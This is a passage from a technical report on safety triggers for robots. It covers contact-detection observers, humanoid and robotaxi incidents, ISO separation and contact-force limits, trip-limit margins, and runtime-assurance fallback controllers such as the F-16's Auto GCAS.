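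The limit cannot be zero because the residual is never quite zero in practice. Sensor noise, errors in the robot model, and friction, which varies with load and temperature, all contribute to it. Haddadin and colleagues recommend running the robot through a representative set of movements without contact, recording the largest residual on each joint, and adding a small margin. In the example, a largest residual of 4 N·m and a margin of 1 N·m would give the limit of 5 N·m. They note that this method keeps false trips down but can miss light contacts and respond late to soft ones.

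The gain involves a similar compromise, because a higher gain makes the observer react faster but also amplifies noise, so the limit has to rise too. Mohammad, Piosik and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors*, measured this effect on a robot whose three jointed legs drive a single platform. For each gain, they set the limits at twice the largest force and torque that the observer estimated during a run without contact. They then had the robot hit an obstacle with its platform and with two different links, and clamp the obstacle between parts of a leg.

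| Gain (per second) | Force limit | Platform collision | First-link collision | Second-link collision | Clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 N | 12 ms | 14 ms | 34 ms | 41 ms |
| 100 | 22 N | 6 ms | 10 ms | 24 ms | 41 ms |
| 135 | 29 N | 6 ms | 10 ms | 25 ms | 47 ms |
| 200 | 43 N | 6 ms | 11 ms | Not detected | Not detected |
| 500 | 108 N | 6 ms | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |

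Raising the gain from 20 to 100 roughly halved the detection time for a platform collision. Raising it further did not make that detection any faster, and the system missed other contacts, including the clamping, where a person would be trapped. An engineer who tested only platform collisions could have chosen the highest gain without noticing the missed contacts. The team also added an IMU, which cost less than €100 with its electronics, to measure the platform's acceleration directly. With the IMU, the system detected all four contacts in 3 to 39 ms, each sooner than the observer with a gain of 135 did at the same 29 N force limit.

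Motor current does not indicate torque reliably in a joint with a high gear ratio, because friction in the gears absorbs part of the torque before it reaches the arm. Grinberg and Ding (2025), in *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor*, avoided this problem by building a low-cost torque sensor that measures after the gears. The observer works the same way with this sensor, but the designer no longer has to model the friction.

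The residuals also give the rough location of a contact. A push on the forearm loads the elbow and the shoulder but not the wrist, so the outermost joint with a residual above its limit indicates which link someone has touched. The residuals do not show where on the link the contact is or how strong it is. In the example above, 10 N·m could come from 20 N at 50 cm or from 50 N at 20 cm. To distinguish such cases, Grinberg and Ding added a force and torque sensor at the base of their two-jointed leg, and they located contacts to within a centimetre on a bench version.

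Some contacts don't show up in the residuals. A force that pushes straight along a link towards its joint's axis, for example, produces no torque at that joint. The method can also misclassify a fault as a contact. A motor that delivers less torque than expected from its current creates a gap between expected and measured momentum, as does a hand on the arm. The observer came from fault detection, and De Luca still teaches the two problems together in *Detection and isolation of robot actuation faults (and collisions)*. Telling faults from contacts matters little on a fixed arm, but a humanoid may need to sit down if a knee motor is weak, or move its arm away if it has touched a person.

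On a legged robot, the ground pushes on the feet at every step, and the observer registers those forces too. *Collision detection and identification for a legged manipulator* (2022) therefore tries to separate the part of the estimated external force due to a collision from the part due to other disturbances. Reacting after the restraint triggers is also harder. Vorndamme, Schappler and Haddadin (2017), in *Collision detection, isolation and identification for humanoids*, stress that a humanoid must stay stable while it reacts, which depends on accurate information about the contact.

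### Humanoid incidents in 2025 and 2026

Press reports of recent accidents involving humanoid robots allow a rough test of these signals. The reports contain no data logs, so they can indicate which signals might have fired but not whether a restraint would have acted in time.

*'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* (Ngo, 2025) describes two incidents with the 47 kg H1. In May 2025, one thrashed while hanging from a crane in a Chinese factory, and Ngo gives no cause. In July, a video showed an H1 owned by the robot-combat company REK thrashing on its hoist until the whole apparatus crashed down close to technicians. REK's Cix Liv blamed human error, saying the team had run a full-body policy while the robot's feet were off the ground. Nobody has independently verified the video, and some viewers suspected a publicity stunt.

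If Liv is right, foot contact was the useful signal, because an interlock could have kept the policy from starting until the feet carried weight. Speed and tracking error might also have triggered the restraint, but only after the thrashing began, and a robot built for dancing and backflips needs generous speed limits. The foot-contact condition also has to depend on what the robot is doing. The H1 hangs from a gantry in one of its normal start-up procedures, and both feet leave the ground in every backflip, so a condition that tripped whenever the feet were unloaded would produce constant false trips. Checking for unloaded feet only when a standing or walking policy starts would avoid this. Without a confirmed cause, it is unknown whether this interlock would have helped in the May incident.

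In the next case, the robot seems to have done what its programmers intended. In mid-2026, a Unitree G1 performing martial arts at an amusement park in Xinjiang kicked a kindergarten-age boy in the stomach. Citing the Yonhap news agency, *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) reports that the boy had leaned in close during a spinning kick and was not seriously injured. Engineers said the robot was functioning as intended, according to *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026). Lim also mentions that in March a G1 injured a child when it swung its arm during a dance at a festival in Shanxi.

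Neither report suggests that the robot's speed, joint positions or balance were abnormal, so a trigger based on them would probably not have fired. A contact sensor would have fired only once the foot had reached the boy. The remaining options are distance and zone entry, with a boundary far enough out to allow for the leg's reach, the child's movement and the robot's stopping time. It is unclear from the reports whether the G1 had any person detection switched on, or how long the boy was within reach. Even if a trigger had fired in time, cutting the power mid-kick could have dropped the robot on the child, a risk that a physical barrier would have avoided.

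The accounts of a test in Shaoxing on 7 September 2026 agree that a humanoid kicked the remote control out of an engineer's hand and that the engineer was unhurt, but they disagree about most other details. La Repubblica's *Cina, robot fuori controllo* identifies the robot as a Unitree, while ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) attributes it to researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to RT en Español's *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026), the developers blamed either faulty feedback in the control system or a badly calibrated motion sensor.

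Two details suggest that the robot may instead have been performing a stored routine with someone standing too close. La7's *Robot umanoide Unitree fuori controllo, calci volanti sfiorano l'ingegnere* reports that the engineer had just started the program when the robot made an attacking movement, turned and kicked. Yıldız (2026), in *Çin'de insansı robot geliştiricisine saldırdı*, adds that it finished with a martial-arts salute.

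The useful signal depends on which explanation is true. If the robot was performing a routine, an interlock on zone entry could have kept it from starting while anyone was within reach of its legs. If a sensor was badly calibrated, tracking error might have looked normal, because the controller would have been comparing its commands with wrong measurements. Comparing that sensor with a second, independent one would have been more likely to reveal the fault.

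If the lost remote carried the stop button, the kick took away the engineer's means of stopping the robot. A heartbeat signal from the remote might not have helped, since an undamaged remote keeps transmitting from the floor. A switch that the operator has to hold down would have tripped when the remote left the engineer's hand. It is unclear from the reports whether this remote had such a switch.

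The evidence is thinner for a crash in Beijing in August 2026, during practice for the World Humanoid Robot Games. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video in which a robot sprints past the finish line without slowing, hits a padded wall and falls. The outlet could not confirm that the video was authentic, although footage from several angles suggests that it was. A speed limit would not have helped, because the robot was meant to run as fast as it could. Comparing the distance to the wall with the distance needed to stop, as a warehouse robot does, could have triggered braking in time. If the controller commanded the robot to slow down, which is not known, the gap between commanded and actual speed would also have revealed the failure.

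### The Cruise collision

A robotaxi accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 is much better documented than the humanoid cases. Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that operated the car, hired the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the technical causes. The accident is relevant here because the car detected the impact and stopped, but then made the injury worse.

A human driver in the next lane hit a pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's path. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports Exponent's finding that the robotaxi had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car. It slowed slightly a fraction of a second before hitting her. Carrier Management (2024) reports that once she fell, most of her body, apart from her legs, was out of view of the lidar, the laser sensor that detects objects. The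 robotaxi's left wheel ran over her before the vehicle stopped.

The software then classified the impact as a side collision instead of a frontal one, so the car pulled over with the woman pinned underneath. It dragged her 20 feet (about 6 m), causing severe injuries (Fortune, 2024). Instead of pulling over, the car could have made an emergency stop where it was.

Contact was therefore the right signal to measure, and the car detected it but chose the wrong response. Pulling over is itself a restraint, meant to bring the car to a safer place than the middle of the road. It is reasonable after a scrape along the side, but it is one of the worst things the car can do when a person is underneath. A specification that listed only "impact detected" as the trigger condition would not have distinguished these cases.

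Another trigger condition could have used information the car already had. The car had been tracking a person directly ahead and registered an impact, and then most of her disappeared from its view. A person who disappears right next to the car at the moment of an impact is probably still beside or beneath it. The trigger could have kept the car stationary until a sensor or a human had confirmed that the space around and beneath it was clear.

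One of the two possible mistakes was also much more harmful than the other. Staying put after a minor side collision blocks a lane, whereas moving after a frontal collision can drag someone. If the signals cannot distinguish the two collisions, the trigger should select the response that does the least harm if the worse one has happened. For the car, that meant standing still, but a humanoid that has knocked someone over may have no equally simple option.

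## Setting the limits from speed, distance, force and delay

A robot that stops when someone comes too close needs a set distance at which to react. The distance must be long enough for the robot to stop before it hits the person, but short enough that it doesn't halt whenever somebody walks past. Engineers can calculate this limit from the speeds of the robot and the person, the contact force allowed, and the time the restraint takes to work.

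### How close a person may come

Standards call the method for distance speed and separation monitoring. The robot keeps measuring how far away the nearest person is, and slows down or stops if that person comes closer than the protective separation distance. ISO first published the formula for this distance in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share their space with workers. It now stands in Annex L of ISO 10218-2:2025, the standard for complete robot installations. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, report that the annex is a binding part of the standard. The formula adds six distances:

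Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

*Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* (Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues, 2021) explains what each term covers. The table applies the formula to a person walking at 1.6 m/s towards a robot arm that is moving towards them at 1.0 m/s. The arm takes 0.1 s to react and another 0.4 s to stop.

| Term | What it covers | Calculation | Distance |
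|---|---|---|---|
| Sh | The person's approach until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) | 0.80 m |
| Sr | The robot's travel before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Ss | The robot's braking distance | 1.0 × 0.4 ÷ 2, for even braking | 0.20 m |
| C | How far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it | Allowance | 0.10 m |
| Zd | Uncertainty in the person's measured position | Allowance | 0.05 m |
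| Zr | Uncertainty in the robot's own position | Allowance | 0.02 m |
| Sp | Protective separation distance | Sum | 1.27 m |

The person's approach makes up almost two-thirds of the total distance because the person keeps walking while the robot reacts and brakes. Each extra 0.1 s of reaction time adds 0.26 m, since the person covers another 0.16 m and the robot another 0.10 m. An extra 0.1 s of braking adds slightly less, 0.21 m, because the robot is slowing down.

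The figure of 1.6 m/s is a convention. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) gives it as the speed to assume when the system cannot measure how fast a person is moving. Within half a metre, the assumed speed rises to 2.0 m/s because a hand can move faster than a walking body. Someone running at 3 m/s would cover 1.5 m in the half-second the example robot needs to stop, and would reach it while it was still moving.

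Some triggers do not account for a person walking towards the robot. The MiR250's protective field extends 215 mm beyond its measured stopping distance, and a person walking towards the robot covers that distance in 0.13 s. The field therefore protects someone standing in the robot's path much better than someone walking towards the robot.

The assumed human speed is the first value to check in a calculation of this kind. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) describes its separation distance for a small arm as conservative, but assumes that people approach at no more than 0.8 m/s, given the size of the workspace. The arm moves at 0.3 m/s, reacts in 0.08 s and stops in 0.15 s, and the allowances total 0.12 m. If the arm brakes at a constant rate, these values give a distance of 0.35 m. For a person approaching at 1.6 m/s, the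 distance would be 0.53 m, about 50% longer.

Delay matters even more when a camera and a neural network have to detect the person. Bricher and Müller tested four such methods on a robot that tightened screws on an engine block next to a worker. Pose estimation locates the body's joints, body recognition draws a box around the person, and two segmentation methods outline either the whole person or each body part. The depth error in the table is their upper estimate of the error in distance from the camera.

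| Method | Longest measured delay | Distance walked in that time | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose estimation | 305 ms | 488 mm | 206 mm |
| Body recognition | 370 ms | 592 mm | 399 mm |
| Body segmentation | 559 ms | 894 mm | 334 mm |
| Body-part segmentation | 812 ms | 1,299 mm | 151 mm |

Body-part segmentation was the most accurate method but also the slowest. Its depth error was 55 mm smaller than that of pose estimation, but a person could walk another 811 mm during its longer delay. The robot still finished the task equally fast with both methods, in about 22.8 seconds, partly because pose estimation sometimes failed to detect hidden limbs, which slowed the robot. With a laser scanner, the task took 27.0 seconds.

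These distances leave out most of the robot's own travel. Bricher and Müller allow only 5 mm for it, based on the 3 ms needed to read the joint angles. But the robot can keep moving at up to 1.6 m/s until it slows down, so with the slowest method it could travel up to another 1.3 m. The delays are also only the longest recorded in five minutes of measurement, so longer ones may be possible. Bricher and Müller present the system as a feasibility study, not a certified safety function.

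### Turning distance into a speed limit

The robot doesn't have to run at full speed until someone comes within 1.27 m and then stop. It can slow down gradually, because a slower robot needs less room. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) uses the separation requirement in this way, to find the highest safe speed at the current distance. With even braking, solving the formula for the robot's speed gives:

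v = √( vh² + (a·Tr)² + 2a·(S − A) ) − a·Tr − vh

Here vh is the person's speed, a the robot's deceleration, Tr its reaction time, S the measured distance, and A the sum of the three allowances. The example robot decelerates at 2.5 m/s² and has allowances of 0.17 m.

| Measured distance | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 1.27 m | 1.00 m/s |
| 1.00 m | 0.75 m/s |
| 0.80 m | 0.55 m/s |
| 0.60 m | 0.33 m/s |

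The restraint triggers when the robot exceeds the speed permitted at its current distance. If the controller slows the robot in time, the restraint does not act.

A worker who walks past the robot or is about to stop still slows it down. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, attribute unnecessary stops to the assumption that people move at a constant speed. Their method also uses the person's measured acceleration to predict how small the gap will become during a worst-case stop. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose a shorter distance for driverless vehicles than for people, and use thermal cameras to tell them apart at up to 4 m. Both methods reduce the margin by relying on an additional measurement. If the camera mistakes a person for a vehicle, the robot applies the shorter distance to the person.

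### How hard a contact may be

Distance limits don't suit a robot that hands parts to a worker. Power and force limiting permits contact but restricts how hard it can be. The standard distinguishes two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps a body part that cannot move away, such as a hand pressed against a table. In transient contact, it strikes a body part that is free to recoil. The limits are stricter for quasi-static contact.

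Each kind has a force limit and a pressure limit for 29 places on the body. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the force limit usually matters when a broad or padded surface touches the person, and the pressure limit when an edge or a tool does. A force of 100 N produces an average pressure of about 14 N/cm² over a disc 30 mm across, and 51 N/cm² over a square with sides of 14 mm. A gripper with narrow fingers can therefore exceed the pressure limit at a force that would be acceptable from the side of the arm.

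For a transient contact, engineers can convert the force limit into a speed limit. *An energy-centric perspective on safety for physical human-robot interaction under ISO guidelines* describes the model in ISO/TS 15066, which treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. The spring represents the soft tissue. At the moment of greatest compression it has absorbed the energy of the impact, which gives:

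v = F ÷ √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/mR + 1/mH

F is the permitted force, k the stiffness of the tissue, and mR and mH are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. The robot's effective mass is the inertia felt at the point of contact, which changes with the arm's posture. If the force limit is 200 N, the tissue stiffness 25 N/mm, and the masses 10 kg and 40 kg, the combined mass μ is 8 kg and the robot may strike the person at up to 0.45 m/s. At that speed, the tissue absorbs 0.8 joules. If the tissue were three times as stiff, the permitted speed would fall to 0.26 m/s.

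The model doesn't apply to clamping, because the motors keep pushing until the restraint stops them. If the robot presses into the same tissue at 100 mm/s, the force rises by 2.5 N every millisecond. A robot that takes 40 ms to stop after the trip could add 100 N. If the permitted force is 150 N, the trigger would therefore have to fire at 50 N. A contact detector that needed a higher limit to avoid false trips would be unsuitable at that speed.

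Measurements on a real robot can give much lower speed limits than the spring model. Bricher and Müller drove a KUKA arm into a force gauge ten times at each of five speeds, with the arm set to stop when the external torque on any joint exceeded 20 N·m. Using the clamping limits, they allowed 200 mm/s near the thighs, 100 mm/s near the hands, chest and upper arms, and 50 mm/s near the head and lower legs. These values apply only to that arm, tool and task. All are below 250 mm/s, the maximum that ISO 10218-2 allows for its "reduced speed" function, so running at reduced speed does not by itself make contact safe. Hartmann and colleagues report that the new standard requires integrators, the companies that install robots, to measure contact forces and pressures.

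### Where the contact limits come from

ISO/TS 15066 allows contact up to the onset of pain but no injury, however slight. Its pressure limits come from a study in which researchers pressed a small metal block against 100 people. The force limits have a weaker basis. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) reports that they are estimates from the literature, which the people who wrote the standard regarded as preliminary.

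Behrens and colleagues sought to replace these estimates with measurements from 112 volunteers at 28 places on the body. An operator imitated clamping by turning a crank that pushed a metal or foam-covered contact piece into the skin at 1 mm per second. The volunteer pressed a switch as soon as the pressure became slightly painful, and the piece sprang back. The team imitated impacts by swinging a weighted pendulum at the volunteer, slightly faster each time, until the volunteer reported pain. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so they would not tense their muscles before an impact. Pain began at different forces in men and women at some of these places, so a single limit for a mixed workforce depends on how many women and men it must protect.

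A pain-based limit also depends on whose pain threshold it uses. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* describes the third quartile of the measured values as the accepted basis for a limit. But three-quarters of the people tested had begun to feel pain at or below the third quartile for pain onset, which fits poorly with a rule that contact must not go beyond the onset of pain. Even these third-quartile values were lower than the limits in ISO/TS 15066, while the values for maximum bearable pain were higher. Very few of the people who reached their maximum bearable pain had even minor bruises. The ISO limits may therefore permit some pain while leaving a margin before injury.

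Other trials have not produced consistent limits. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* tested impacts on 37 people and found that its results differed considerably from earlier ones because each study used different contact conditions. *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain* lists the size of the contact surface and the person's body mass among the factors that affect pain. An engineer who takes a limit from a table should therefore check that the robot's contact surface resembles the one used in the tests.

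The data also leave out some of the most serious cases. Behrens and colleagues did not test the neck muscle because their physicians feared that a blow could damage nearby nerves. Their volunteers stood or sat with the tested body part held in place, so the results don't cover a worker who loses balance after a push. ISO's 2016 specification, *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots*, does not apply to non-industrial robots, such as the G1 that kicked a boy at an amusement park, although ISO considers its principles useful elsewhere.

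A falling humanoid is even further from the conditions of these tests. If the centre of mass of a 47 kg robot drops by half a metre, the fall releases about 230 joules, nearly 300 times the energy in the impact example. Only part of that energy would reach a person underneath, but a contact trigger could not remove it after the robot had landed.

### Placing the trip limit below the safety limit

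A safety limit is a speed or force that the robot must never exceed. The trip limit has to be lower, because the measurement may be wrong and the robot does not respond at once. Designers often choose the gap between the two limits by experience, but nuclear engineers calculate it, and their method works equally well for a robot.

US regulations require a nuclear plant's protective devices to correct an abnormal situation before it exceeds a safety limit. *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), Regulatory Guide 1.105 from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains how to choose the settings for these devices. It endorses ANSI/ISA 67.04.01, an International Society of Automation standard reaffirmed in 2025. The method starts at the safety limit and subtracts an allowance for changes during the response, then another for possible instrument error.

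Suppose, for example, that a robot's tool must never exceed 250 mm/s. Its speed measurement has three independent errors: 10 mm/s from the joint encoders, 5 mm/s from the model of the arm's geometry, and 8 mm/s from drift since the last calibration. The speed can also rise by 40 mm/s while the restraint responds.

1. Subtract the overshoot from the safety limit: 250 − 40 = 210 mm/s. The true speed must not be higher than this when the restraint trips.
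2. Combine the independent errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares: √(10² + 5² + 8²) ≈ 14 mm/s.
3. Subtract the combined error: 210 − 14 = 196 mm/s. This is the highest acceptable trip limit.

Adding the three errors directly would give 23 mm/s and a trip limit of 187 mm/s. The square-root rule allows a smaller margin because independent errors rarely all reach their extremes in the same direction at once. The rule is not valid for errors with a common cause or for an error that is always in the same direction. If a wrongly entered tool length makes the measured speed always 6 mm/s too low, the engineer must subtract the full 6 mm/s, which lowers the trip limit to 190 mm/s.

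The engineer also needs evidence for the size of each error. The ISA standard requires a bound that covers 95 percent of the errors, with 95 percent confidence that it does. The fewer the measurements, the wider the bound must be. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the bound is about 3.4 standard deviations for ten measurements and about 2.2 for a hundred. If there isn't enough data for a statistical estimate, the engineer has to choose a bounding value and document why.

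Drift is harder to handle because manufacturers may state it for a shorter period than the time between calibrations. The NRC gives the example of an instrument whose drift is stated for six months but which stays in service for 24. Suppose the speed measurement in the robot example drifts by up to 4 mm/s in six months. If each period's drift is independent of the last, the square-root rule gives 8 mm/s after two years, the figure used above. If the drift continues in one direction, it reaches 16 mm/s, the combined error rises to almost 20 mm/s, and the trip limit falls to 190 mm/s. The NRC reports that nuclear plants have had operational problems because their settings did not allow enough for drift and changing conditions.

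In this example, the overshoot takes up nearly three times as much of the margin as the measurement errors. A tool that accelerates at 2 m/s² gains 40 mm/s in 20 ms. If the response took 40 ms, the overshoot would be 80 mm/s and the trip limit only 156 mm/s. A better speed sensor would raise the trip limit by at most 14 mm/s, so a designer who needs a higher limit should usually shorten the response first. Filtering a noisy signal adds delay, and every 10 ms of added delay lowers the trip limit by 20 mm/s.

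The robot also has to work below the trip limit. Since the measured speed can be 14 mm/s too high as well as too low, a tool moving at 185 mm/s could trip the restraint. Keeping the tool below about 182 mm/s avoids this, but that working speed is more than a quarter below the safety limit of 250 mm/s.

The separation formula works the same way, with approach and braking terms replacing the overshoot. It is stricter about measurement errors because it adds the two position uncertainties in full. Combining the uncertainties of 0.05 m and 0.02 m by the square-root rule instead would shorten the 1.27 m distance by only 16 mm, so there is almost no benefit in departing from the standard on this point.

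### When one of the inputs is missing

These calculations need a known safety limit and upper bounds on sensor error and response time. Industrial arms usually provide all three, but humanoids and camera-based systems often lack at least one.

Even a quantity that is easy to measure can lack a single safe limit. The robot Digit, for example, withstands a much harder push if it comes suddenly than if it builds up gradually. A force limit low enough for gradual pushes would trigger the restraint during many sudden pushes that the robot could withstand, and a limit set for sudden pushes would trigger it too late during a gradual one. Adjusting the limit to allow for sensor error does not solve this problem.

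An error margin also works only if the sensor's reading is roughly correct. Bricher and Müller found that their recognition methods could not identify a human body in certain poses. An allowance of 0.15 m covers a person whom the camera places 0.15 m too far away, but not a person whom it misses. The specification has to treat a missed detection as a separate failure, for example by requiring a second sensor that works differently. Depth errors also grow with distance. At 6 m from the camera, the error for some body parts exceeded half a metre, so the allowance is valid only within a stated range.

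The response time is the hardest input to obtain for a walking robot. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) examines a humanoid in a work cell with a light curtain across the open side. To place the curtain, the study uses a formula from ISO 13855, the standard on positioning safeguards:

S = K·T + 8·(d − 14)

The formula gives S in millimetres, where K is the person's approach speed in mm/s, T is the total stopping time in seconds, and d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. With a walking speed of 1,600 mm/s, a stopping time of 0.5 s and a 30 mm detection size, the curtain must stand 928 mm from the hazard. Drives and Controls reports that the 2024 edition of the standard restates the formula as S = K·T + DDS + Z and sets a minimum of 100 mm. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, notes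 that the revision adds supplemental distances that depend on the application.

Neither version is sufficient for a humanoid, because the formula assumes that the hazard stays in place, and a humanoid may be walking towards the curtain. Walking at 0.5 m/s would add 250 mm to the distance in the example, so the study restricts the robot's speed and the points it may walk to. The stopping time is also uncertain, because it depends on the balancing policy and on where the robot is in its stride. If the robot needed a full second to stop at an unfavourable point in its stride, the distance would grow from 1,178 to 2,228 mm. The study therefore bases its distance on the longest stopping time measured, and does not present the result as a certified separation.

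## Triggering while a safe stop is still possible

The humanoid behind the light curtain takes an uncertain amount of time to stop because it has to keep its balance while stopping. Cutting its power would make it fall. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, the Siemens study of that work cell, calls this the "fail-passive gap". Machinery standards assume that a machine becomes safe when it loses power, but a humanoid stays upright only while its motors, sensors and balance software keep working.

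A trigger that cuts a walking robot's power can cause an accident. So can one that commands a controlled stop, if it fires when the robot cannot stop. The trigger condition therefore has to account for which restraint the robot has and whether that restraint would work from the robot's current state.

### Why the moment of the stop matters

Halfway through a normal step, a humanoid has one foot on the ground and its weight is already moving past that foot. It can keep walking because the other foot is about to land, but it would topple if the controller froze its joints at that instant. It has to finish the step before it can stand still. When both feet are already on the ground, it can slow down much sooner.

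Braking harder does not always help, because an abrupt halt can disturb the robot more than its balance controller can correct. A fixed arm does not need to balance, so its designers can usually treat the quickest stop as the safest.

The Siemens team measured stopping times of 0.3 to 1.0 s on a Unitree G1 that was moving small cubes between two workstations. Before the robot starts to slow down, the signal has to travel from the light curtain through a safety controller and a wireless link to the robot's computer. This takes up to about 0.12 s in normal operation, so the longest response is about 1.1 s. Stopping the robot accounts for almost nine-tenths of that, so a faster light curtain would make little difference.

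The team also broke the robot's wireless link in four ways, including switching off the access point and disconnecting an antenna, and tested each three times. The robot came to a balanced standstill in all 12 trials, within 0.5 to 1.3 s. A humanoid can therefore lose its wireless link without falling, but 12 trials are too few to estimate reliably how often the stop would fail. A stop that fails one time in ten would still have a 28 percent chance of working in all 12.

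Engineers can calculate that failure rate for an ordinary emergency stop. In the Siemens reference design that the study uses for comparison, two contactors cut the power, with a combined rate of about 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. On the humanoid, the balance controller takes the place of the contactors, and nobody has established a failure rate for it. The risk also continues after the stop, because the robot must keep balancing for as long as it stands.

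### Handing over to a fallback controller

Control engineers call the general scheme for systems of this kind runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a primary controller that does the useful work. This controller may be a person or a neural network, and nobody has verified it to the standard that safety requires. The system also has a simpler fallback controller that can keep it safe, and a monitor that passes on the primary controller's commands as long as they are safe and otherwise overrides them.

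In one version, the Simplex architecture, the monitor switches completely from the primary controller to the fallback, which *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes as a verified baseline controller. Another version changes each command only as much as safety requires, for example by lowering a commanded speed instead of braking to a halt.

Engineers who use either version have to verify the monitor and the fallback, but not the primary controller. They can retrain a walking policy without repeating the safety proof, provided the robot's body and the fallback stay the same. The proof depends on how well the engineers' model matches the real machine, and it covers only the specified safety limits, not whether the robot completes its job. In the Siemens cell, for example, interrupting the robot while it handled a cube could leave the cube in an unknown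 position.

Runtime assurance depends on distinguishing two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that breaks no safety limit. The safe set contains only the states from which a given controller can keep the system within those limits. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. The car has not hit anything, so it is in the constraint set. But even braking hard, at 8 m/s², it would need about 125 m to stop, so it left the safe set well before this point.

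The monitor therefore has to switch before the robot leaves the fallback's safe set. At every check, it predicts the state at the next check and applies this rule:

Keep the primary controller if x(t + Δ) ∈ S. Otherwise, switch to the fallback now.

Here x is the robot's state, t the present time, Δ the time between checks, and S the set of states from which the fallback succeeds. If the monitor tested only the present state instead of looking one check ahead, it would react after the robot had left S, when the fallback might no longer work.

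For a simple machine, engineers can calculate S in advance. When that is too hard, the monitor can simulate the fallback from the predicted state and test whether it ends safely. The computer must finish the simulation before the next check.

The rule gives the latest safe moment to switch, and designers have to decide how much earlier to act. Suppose a wheeled robot is driving towards a wall at 2 m/s. Its fallback brakes at 2.5 m/s², which stops the robot in 0.8 m. The monitor checks the distance every 50 ms, during which the robot covers another 0.1 m, so it has to switch to the fallback once the distance falls below 0.9 m. If the robot turns away at 1 m, the monitor does not interfere.

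Suppose a wet floor cuts the braking to 2 m/s². The robot then needs 1 m to stop, and with the same switching point it could hit the wall at up to 0.9 m/s. Switching at 1.2 m would prevent that collision, but it would also stop the robot every time it was going to turn away at 1 m. Engineers who are less certain of the fallback's performance have to switch earlier and accept more false trips.

For the wheeled robot, switching earlier is always at least as safe as switching later. But a humanoid can stop safely only during parts of each step, so waiting a tenth of a second for a foot to land may be safer than acting at once. Because a person can break a light curtain at any point in the stride, the specification should state whether the robot may finish its step before stopping, and include the time for that step in the response time.

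### Switching late in a fighter jet

The US Air Force has used late switching on its F-16 fighters since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes over when a pilot is about to fly a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes cause 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The pilot is the primary controller, and the fallback is a single autopilot manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at 5 g.

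Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a system that predicts an aircraft's path from its position and altitude, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash looks likely, the system first prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, it flies an avoidance manoeuvre and then hands back control.

The designers gave the system three requirements, in order of priority:

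1. Do no harm: it must not put the aircraft or the pilot in danger, or exceed what either can withstand.
2. Do not interfere: it must let the pilot fly low, fight and keep close formation, and act only when it has to.
3. Prevent collisions.

Preventing collisions is the system's lowest priority, although it is the reason for building it. Fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, and a system that pulled up whenever the ground was near would make that impossible. An unexpected climb could also endanger an aircraft in close formation. The Air Force therefore has the system wait. In its first save, it acted at the "very last possible second", a programme manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine.

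In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona in a turn of nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues recount that his aircraft dived from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet (from about 5,200 to 2,400 m) in under ten seconds. His instructor radioed three times for him to recover, but he was unconscious, so an emergency stop that relied on him would have been useless. The aircraft's automatic recovery system took over at about the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet (900 m) above the ground.

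Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably because it is slightly older. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of these crashes. The system was still in service in March 2026, when Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* showed a technician working on its components. The save counts are evidence for the third requirement but not the second, because they do not include the times the system pulled up needlessly.

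Late switching suits the F-16 because its fallback is highly predictable. Shapiro reports that the system performed 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 test flights without a failure. The terrain is also mapped and doesn't move. A humanoid's fallback has no comparable record, and the people and objects around the robot move. Switching as late as the F-16 does, without that evidence, would leave no margin if a stop took longer than expected.

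### Learning where a humanoid can stop

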